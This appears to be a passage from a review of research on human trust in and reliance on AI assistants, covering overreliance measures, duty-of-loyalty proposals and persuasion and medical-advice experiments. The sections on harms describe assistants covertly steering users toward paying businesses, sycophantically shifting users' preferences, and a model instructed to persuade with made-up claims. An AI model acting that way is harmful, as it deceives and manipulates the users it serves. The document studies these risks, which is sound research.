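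A student who can check answers can get more than 85 of the 100 right. If she could always tell whether her own answer or the assistant's was right, she would get about 94, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the answer by following the path.

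*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) also distinguishes two ways to grade reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the accepted answer turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if accepting it had the better expected result at the time. The student who scores 85 accepts 75 answers, of which 7.5 on average are wrong. Accepting those wrong answers is overreliance by outcome but not by strategy. Some overreliance by outcome is therefore unavoidable for anyone who uses an imperfect assistant and can't check its answers, so finding some in a study doesn't by itself show that users made poor decisions.

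### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The simplest measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is the fraction of the way they move from their first answer toward the AI's, so someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

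To measure overreliance, researchers have to account for the AI's errors, and they do so in different ways. They can measure the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or the share of wrong answers that people accepted. These measures are easy to confuse, but one can rise while the other falls.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant gets 40 of 100 answers wrong. A wary user accepts all 60 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 25 per cent of the 80 answers she accepts are wrong, and she accepts 50 per cent of the wrong answers. The developer then releases a version that gets only 10 of 100 wrong, and she relaxes and accepts everything except one wrong answer. Now 9 of the 99 answers she accepts are wrong, about 9 per cent, but she accepts 9 of the 10 wrong answers, or 90 per cent.

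The developer could accurately report that the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 25 to 9 per cent, and a critic could accurately report that the share of wrong answers the user accepted rose from 50 to 90 per cent. The user is better off for the moment, because she acts on 9 wrong answers instead of 20. But she has almost stopped catching errors, and would be at serious risk if the assistant got worse or if the few remaining errors were the dangerous ones.

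Published studies don't agree on a formula. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists several definitions, some based on accuracy and others on different ratios. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower one, which counts only cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person switched. This isolates the harm from the advice but leaves out people who start without an answer, as many users of chat assistants do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people decided in more than one step, which suits these formulas better than it reflects ordinary use.

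### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

All these measures concern reliance. Researchers mostly measure trust itself with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed the most common one in 2000 for automation. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system". *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses the questionnaire and reprints the statements. Many researchers reverse the scores on the five negative statements and average all twelve into one trust score.

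In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a questionnaire can measure trust and distrust with a single score. They showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. A single score fitted the ratings poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one standard index of fit still did not meet its threshold. The two scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the roughly −0.95 that had led the questionnaire's designers to treat trust and distrust as opposites. Someone may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its references, and averaging the two would give the same score as having no opinion yet. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

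Trust ratings averaged 4.57 for a chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for one that made errors such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Anyone can spot that error, so the result doesn't show that ratings would also fall for an assistant that got drug interactions wrong in fluent prose. The viewers also had nothing to lose, and Jacovi and colleagues hold that there is no trust to measure without risk.

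Trust scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's trust scores and how often they followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in following it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust. Only belief in the AI's competence predicted whether people changed their decisions after talking to it, and the effect was small.

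The trust people report in a questionnaire can differ from their reliance on AI, partly because the questionnaire covers the system in general, while people rely on it one answer at a time. People also rely on AI for reasons other than trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but relied on it heavily, and social barriers discouraged them from consulting human experts. Experimenters can also mistake checking for reliance. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the claim survived the check and the participant then gave the same answer as the AI, an experimenter who simply counted agreements would record that as following advice.

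A better questionnaire would still not show whether someone's trust is warranted. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use AI, describes a newer three-statement scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on it. But according to the review, a high or low score can't by itself establish good judgement. Whether a score of 6 out of 7 is sensible depends on how trustworthy the assistant is.

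### Decisions without a right answer

Every measure based on accuracy requires someone to know which answers were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many real decisions have no right answer. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was well calibrated, but knowing this helps little in judging whether the decision was good. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience, but the tool's recommendation did not take these options into account.

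Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people can list the options and possible outcomes in advance. In a large-world problem, some of the options, the outcomes and even the person's goals are unknown. Calibration requires a known right answer, fixed goals and a settled list of options. Experimenters usually choose tasks that meet these conditions, or simplify a large-world problem until it meets them. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems but object to using it for all problems.

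Benk and Sokol argue that better formal models, like that of Guo and colleagues, are not enough for harder decisions. In their view, such models assume known payoffs, so they work only once someone has settled what the decision is about.

The reply seems stronger in the hiker's case than they allow. If a model's payoffs include injury as well as walking time, a tool that ignores shelter will score badly, however accurate its distances are. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool fulfilled a contract about distance, but the hiker needed one about safety. Nobody could calculate the risk of a fall exactly, but even a rough estimate would have counted against the exposed path.

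Warranted trust is harder to measure when the user's goals are unsettled. A woman might ask an assistant whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse. She can check its claims about pay and the length of the course, so the usual measures apply to those claims. They don't apply to the advice as a whole, because she will never find out how the other choice would have gone. The conversation may also change what she wants. If the assistant persuades her to value security more, and she keeps her job and is content, the advice was good by her new goals and perhaps bad by her original ones. A formal model can score the advice by either set of goals, but someone has to decide first which set to use.

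## How misplaced trust is said to harm users

An assistant that persuades a woman to keep her secure job may have helped her think, or it may have pushed her toward the choice that suited someone else. Writers who worry about misplaced trust argue that she often couldn't tell which had happened. Their arguments differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps:

1. People who trust an assistant check its answers less and are less guarded with it.
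2. The assistant will sometimes be wrong, and will sometimes serve its developer or another company at the user's expense.
3. The user can't tell from the conversation when either is happening.
4. So the assistant can steer a trusting user toward choices that suit someone else, and the user may disclose too much or hand over decisions without realising it.

At most, this shows that such harm can happen, not how often it does. Step 2 also combines two dangers, errors and divided loyalty. Better accuracy removes only the first and may make the second worse, because people who reasonably trust an assistant that has always been right about drug interactions may then follow its advice about which pharmacy to use.

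### Manipulation, privacy loss and autonomy

Persuading someone with reasons means offering considerations relevant to the choice and letting the person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, for example by inventing urgency, exploiting loneliness or hiding an option. An assistant that truthfully tells the woman what nurses earn is persuading her. If it detects that she is anxious and tells her one story after another about failed career changes, it is manipulating her, even if every story is true.

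*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American advocacy groups, uses the related term "dark pattern" for a user interface designed with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice". Because this definition depends on the effect, nobody has to prove what the company intended. But it was evidently written for screens and buttons, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as part of its interface.

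Autonomy here means deciding by one's own values with a fair picture of the options. Delegating a task doesn't have to reduce autonomy. A traveller who tells an assistant to book any decent hotel under $150 has decided what matters to her. But if the assistant considers only hotels that have paid its developer, it makes part of the decision she thought she was making herself.

People lose privacy when their information goes somewhere they did not expect when they gave it. The man on warfarin loses no privacy by mentioning the drug to get an answer about ibuprofen, but he does if the developer passes the fact to an insurer, even if he never finds out. Companies can also learn things nobody told them. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as booking and paying with little supervision. An agent with access to someone's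 calendar, bank account and messages could infer cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated errands.

### Friends, services and double agents

Manzini and colleagues illustrate steering with an assistant that books hotels that have paid for placement. They also describe how an assistant's friendly manner can lead users to feel that it shares their values. These users may tell it highly sensitive information, which criminals could use for fraud if they obtained it. Users can also entrust an assistant with more than they realise after an update. An assistant that used to only give advice might now be able to make payments or phone people in an imitation of the user's voice.

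In *AI and Trust* (2023), Schneier argues that the danger comes from confusing two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in a friend's intentions. Social trust is trust in strangers and organisations, and it depends on laws and technologies that make their behaviour predictable. A friend and the Post Office may both deliver a package across town, but only the friend does it out of friendship. Schneier argues that people often think of companies as friends, and that companies encourage this because they profit from it.

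Schneier thinks AI will make the confusion worse, because people converse with assistants and will reveal far more to them than to a search engine. He calls existing online services "double agents", which appear to work for the user while also working for their owners. Amazon's search results, for instance, include products whose sellers paid for their position. An assistant that recommends a single airline could be doing so because the airline paid, and the user would have no list of alternatives to compare it with.

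Schneier's examples suggest that mistaking a service for a friend isn't necessary for the harm. Hardly anyone regards Amazon's search box as a friend, yet sellers still find it worth paying for placement in its results. The essay is a forecast based on how internet companies behaved and includes no measurements of assistants. Products have since moved closer to what it describes. Amazon introduced an agent in April 2025 that buys from other companies' websites, and in May 2026 made it part of Alexa for Shopping. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Shoppers therefore can't rule out that the agent favours Amazon, though the lack of disclosure doesn't show that it does.

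An assistant can also steer users more slowly, without paid placement. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes an assistant that its developer has tuned to keep people engaged. It agrees with users when it should push back, and over many conversations their preferences may shift toward ones it can satisfy more easily. Each reply looks helpful, so even a user who reads every one carefully may not notice the shift.

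### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Schneier's remedy is to treat the companies that control AI as fiduciaries. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act in another person's interests because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement and can't easily check it. The duty would fall on companies because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with.

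Lange gives the fullest argument that developers already owe this duty morally. Developers control how an assistant behaves, users can't inspect its training, and users rely on it more as they share more with it. A fiduciary must also have undertaken to act for the other person, which is why employers aren't fiduciaries for their staff despite having control over their interests. On Lange's account, a developer gives this undertaking implicitly by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests and invites reliance on that basis.

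A developer can breach a duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange draws a comparison with a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her judgement was compromised. Likewise, the hotel that paid for placement may be excellent. Not having to show harm is useful because harm is hard to prove. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users can't see this kind of steering and usually lose little by it, so lawsuits alone wouldn't stop it.

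Lange holds that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the assistant. If that fails, it must stop the activity. This rule would be severe for developers who train assistants to maximise engagement, because the conflict is part of the training, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice.

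Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four narrower obligations for companies whose agents act on a user's behalf:

- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent
- don't steer users toward one's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests
- get informed consent before using their data for anything beyond the task
- get consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones

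They think this needs legislation, because existing agency law would require the user to control the company's actions directly. Marks disagrees in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. Courts have long decided case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary, and Marks argues that they could start doing so for AI now.

Legislators have made little progress. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots* (2025), a state senate bill, would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. It would also require makers of companion-like chatbots to prevent emotional dependence. In June 2026, Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, still listed it only as introduced. The bill defines best interests as "those interests affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which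 identifies the relevant interests but not how to tell what would serve them. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) counts the bill among the "more sweeping and restrictive" state measures.

Some critics fear that a duty of loyalty would achieve too little. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) objected to a similar earlier proposal for online platforms. They feared it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that act very fast, on a vast scale and for reasons nobody can interpret.

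A loyal assistant, one that must act in the user's best interests, might also be overbearing. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) considers a user who asks for the best vape. The assistant might refuse, putting its developer's idea of health above the user's choice. Erickson proposes that it act as an adviser, warning of the risks but still giving the information, and refuse only egregious requests. That is sensible, but companies and courts would still have to decide which requests are egregious.

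### Objections to the steps

Users may be more discerning than step 1 implies. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of persuasion assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. On this view, users will start checking an assistant's answers once they notice a few mistakes.

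These defences are weaker against an assistant than against a salesman. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they have little to compare the answer with. They can't consider its developer's incentives if they don't know that hotels are paying. Still, someone can be willing to depend on an assistant and also check its answers, just as pilots who trust each other read out a checklist. Step 1 is true by definition only if trusting something means no longer questioning it, as on Nguyen's account. Otherwise, researchers have to test whether it is true.

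Developers also have a commercial reason to serve users well, which counts against the second half of step 2. Manzini and colleagues accept that developers usually try to match users' preferences to win and keep customers. But customers leave over failures they notice, and a traveller who overpays by $20 for a pleasant room may never notice. An AI system can also please users without serving them well, as when a sycophantic assistant agrees with their mistakes.

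Step 3 is most convincing for a single user who sees only their own chat. An outside tester could send an assistant the same travel request hundreds of times and see whether paying hotels come up more often than their price and quality would explain. The company could also tell users if it favours paying hotels. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when they don't. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough, because users need the time and skill to act on it, need an alternative to switch to, and may never see the options the agent rejected. Erickson raises the concern that disclosing conflicts could undermine trust, but suggests that candour might strengthen it in the long run. If the assistant does favour paying hotels, though, some loss of trust is warranted.

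A deeper objection is that trust may not cause the harm at all. If employees have to book through a company assistant that offers only hotels that paid for placement, they will end up in one of those hotels whether or not they trust the assistant. Schneier himself says that people may have no choice but to use AI systems run by powerful companies. Privacy loss can also happen without trust, since a wary user's data may go to the same advertisers as a trusting user's. Trust makes a difference only where users could protect themselves, for instance by comparing prices or not disclosing a diagnosis. In other cases, lowering their trust would achieve nothing, but a duty on the developer could still help.

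The user may also want to hand over a decision. Someone who hates planning holidays saves time by delegating the task and may accept a slightly worse hotel in return. This is a good reply when the user knows roughly what she has handed over, but it is weaker when she doesn't or when the assistant has changed what she wants. If Lange is right that long use can shift people's preferences, a user's satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that the assistant served her original goals.

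Finally, warnings about misplaced trust can also do harm, since a user who becomes warier without getting better at spotting errors will reject good answers too. Caution about privacy can do more harm. If the man with the sore back doesn't mention his warfarin because he fears where the information will go, even a perfect assistant may tell him that ibuprofen is fine. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust is probably more common in some groups, such as older people and communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged, and that these groups could therefore miss out on the benefits.

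### What each side predicts

Those who worry about misplaced trust and their critics expect different answers to three questions that researchers can study.

| Question | If misplaced trust is a major cause of harm | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Does reliance fall when accuracy falls? | Only a little, provided the answers still sound as good | Yes, once users have met some errors |
| Do trusting users disclose more? | Yes, and raising their trust makes them disclose more | Disclosure depends mainly on what users need help with |
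| Do users regret deferring to the assistant? | Often, once they learn what it left out or whom it served | Seldom, because they chose to hand the decision over |

None of these tests is decisive. If reliance falls when accuracy falls, users are responding to errors they can detect, but they might still not notice when an assistant serves someone else. Testing for that would require keeping the assistant's accuracy the same while changing whose interests it serves. A link between trust and disclosure could also arise because people who confide in an assistant without apparent harm come to trust it more. Regret is the hardest to interpret. A traveller who never learns of the cheaper hotel has nothing to regret, so researchers would have to tell her about it before asking whether she is glad she left the choice to the assistant.

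## Experiments: does reliance follow accuracy?

Researchers have varied how often an assistant's advice is right to test whether people rely less on a less accurate one. The results have depended mainly on whether people learn after a decision if the advice was correct (ground-truth feedback).

### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The correct answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. The questions were so hard that participants got about half of them right, no better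 than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually a language model, and answered them again. Depending on the group, the advisor argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. They had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up.

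In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95 per cent switched to the advisor's answer if it had been right four times, 80 per cent if it had been right twice, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong four times in a row. So the students learned from the advisor's record, but not enough. When a question has only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the other answer.

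The 61 per cent figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the last question. They picked one that the student had been among the least sure about, so many students' answers were little more than guesses, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The advisor was also right on that question for about half the students. On earlier questions, where students had felt sure of their answers, the share persuaded by the always-wrong advisor fell from 56 to 35 per cent over the four conversations.

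Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the advisor's record made almost no difference. On the last question, the advisor persuaded 90 per cent of students if it had always been right and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong.

Experiment 3 was a harder test of persuasion. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only short hints. Among those who had conversations with feedback, 67 per cent gave up their correct answer if the advisor had been right before, and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so the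 advisor's bad record did not detectably put students off. The ten-point difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that they preferred the bad advisor.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the AI advisor's answer on the last question.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure; advisor right for half the participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
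| 2 | Same as in Experiment 1 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct; advisor wrong | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and correct; advisor wrong | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure; advisor right for half the participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Feedback also made people more likely to give up a correct answer. In Experiment 3, those who had seen the advisor proved right four times did so 67 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who had seen no feedback. Their choice was defensible, because 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, while the advisor had not yet made a mistake. Feedback showed people how reliable the advisor was overall, which improves calibration, but it didn't help them spot the one bad answer.

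### Hints and human advisors

Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "an experimental AI assistant" that named an answer. On the last question, hints persuaded 17 per cent of students, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. Among students who received feedback, the record mattered for hints too, with 25 per cent following a hint if earlier ones had been right and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. On the main measure, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between hints and conversations in how much the record mattered. This suggests that people were learning how far to rely on a signal rather than building a relationship with the advisor.

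Experiment 4 compared AI advisors with human ones. The researchers recruited American adults online, gave them all feedback, and paired each decision-maker with either GPT-5 or another participant whom they had told which answer to defend. Across all five conversations, decision-makers ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human 65 per cent. On the last question, human advisors who had always been right persuaded 51 per cent of decision-makers, and those who had been right half the time persuaded 45 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable.

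These human advisors had no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they were defending an answer they had themselves rejected. Some supported a correct answer with nonsense, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would follow an AI over an expert such as a pharmacist.

In the first conversation, before anyone knew the AI's record, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI advisors and lose that trust when they see mistakes. A good record may still increase reliance. The AI was mostly defending true answers in those first conversations, and in a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, its success rate rose from 74 to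 90 per cent.

People also struggled to tell why an advisor was wrong. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it on the last question. They thought it about as likely that the advisor had made errors (5.7 out of 7) as that it had been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Outside the laboratory, a traveller whose assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for it may think it made an honest mistake, and so double-check the next hotel but keep trusting the assistant's other recommendations.

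The evidence for the finding about feedback is more limited than four experiments might suggest. Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the evidence on what happens without it comes entirely from students at one American university who talked to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Nobody paid the students for correct answers, and in Experiment 1 their conversations averaged 1.2 minutes.

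### Why people miss errors that nobody points out

Participants without feedback sometimes resisted false claims. In the first conversation, across the four experiments, the AI persuaded 82 per cent of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 60 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had resisted an advisor's false claims were no more suspicious of it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

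People also resisted false arguments better when they already knew something about the question. The researchers estimated that arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood gave the AI an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90 per cent confident in their answer, but only about one point with people who were 50 per cent confident. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, which is where they are worst at noticing a false answer.

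Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who read a model's usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were most confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with none. The longer explanations didn't help them judge which answers were right. Their average AUC, on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

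People were sensibly less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", but the models' usual explanations seldom expressed such doubt. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated an assistant that conveys its confidence accurately, by selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

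Participants' own answers did not improve, however. In the multiple-choice versions, they also answered each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Without a better source to turn to, they could not benefit from knowing that an answer was doubtful.

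Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were right. People used to asking easier questions would have expected higher accuracy. That may explain some of their overconfidence, but not their inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Adopting wrong answers

Participants in those experiments had to read the model's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult an assistant while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A hidden instruction made the assistant, GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

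In Shaw and Nave's first study, 359 people solved seven puzzles each, and those with access to an AI assistant consulted it on just over half of them. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the assistant were also 12 points out of 100 more confident than those without it, although half its answers were wrong.

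The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. People without the assistant solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent of those on which it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, counting puzzles on which people didn't consult the assistant. If having it available made no difference on those puzzles, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it. That is still a large drop, but agreeing with a wrong answer doesn't show that someone stopped thinking, since they may have thought about the puzzle and made the usual mistake.

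In another study, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been correct. These people rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92 per cent against 88), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. The assistant was right or wrong at random, so its past accuracy couldn't help people predict whether its next answer would be right. They probably did better because they checked the puzzles more carefully. Since the same people got both pay and feedback, the study can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

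Shaw and Nave also found that people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This supports the claim that trusting users check less. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used got almost all of them wrong.

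In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When the researchers paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, people consulted the AI a little less and got 17 per cent right. When people with AI were reminded of the money before every question, the share of questions they declined rose only from 2 to 8 per cent, while people with the same reminders and no AI declined 41 per cent. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

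Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, and three newer models they tried often answered all but the hardest correctly. Participants had no warning that the AI was weak on films, and they might reasonably have expected a computer to answer better than they could. It is more worrying that so few kept the option of not answering. If developers train models to guess when they lack the answer, as Kalai and colleagues argue, people who would have admitted ignorance may confidently repeat the model's guess instead.

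### Medical advice

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had sent to HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four doctors then rated the model's answers. By their ratings, 56 per cent were accurate, and the researchers put the rest, both doubtful and wrong, in a low-accuracy group.

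About 100 lay people took part in each of three experiments. In one, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply, and were right about half the time. In another, participants who weren't told who had written the replies rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be likely to follow them. Some of the doctors' replies were hurried and full of typing errors, and people found the AI's easier to understand, which may partly explain these results. Participants also didn't have to act on the advice they said they would follow.

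Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People using those models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

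Some of the loss occurred because users left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of it. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Users added to the loss by leaving correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Users seem to have dropped correct suggestions more because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones than because they trusted the assistant too little. Of the conditions the models suggested during conversations, 34 per cent were relevant, compared with 39 per cent of those users finally listed, so users had trimmed the list almost without regard to which suggestions were good. Trusting the assistant more would have led them to keep more bad suggestions as well as more good ones. In one pair of conversations, two users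 described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and told the other, who needed to trust it less, to lie down in a dark room.

Medical training seems to help people use language models for diagnosis. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) describes a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed rheumatic diseases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than lay people which facts to give a model and which of its suggestions fit a case, though the two trials also differed in their models and tasks.

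How much lay people should rely on an assistant also depends on how well they would do alone. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right 58 to 76 per cent of the time and lay people 47 to 62 per cent. These ranges overlap, so someone who overruled one of these models and went to a doctor wasn't necessarily relying on it too little. Newer models may well do better.

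### From one mistake to other tasks

A user who catches an assistant in a mistake has to decide what else to doubt. An invented reference is a good reason to check the assistant's other references, but perhaps a weak reason to doubt its grammar. The user may undertrust the assistant by generalizing too far from the mistake, or miss the same kind of error again by not generalizing enough.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of those who used language models, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one. Some of the large losses followed a single hallucination. After seeing one in the survey, a participant wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

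About 11 per cent said they adjusted their trust to the situation, often according to how much an error would matter. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. Checking important answers more carefully is sensible, but a question's importance doesn't change how likely the assistant is to get it right. Trusting answers more when errors seem harmless therefore gives no protection against frequent errors on matters that only seem trivial. The survey also relied on self-reports and didn't observe how people used an assistant afterwards.

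The students in Jones and colleagues' study carried a lesson from one question to the next, but only when they had feedback. All the questions were broadly similar, so the experiments can't show whether someone who catches an assistant in a mistake about probability will doubt what it says about drugs, or whether someone impressed by an assistant's logic will trust it to count objects in a picture, which Kelly and colleagues found to be a weak spot.

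### Algorithm aversion

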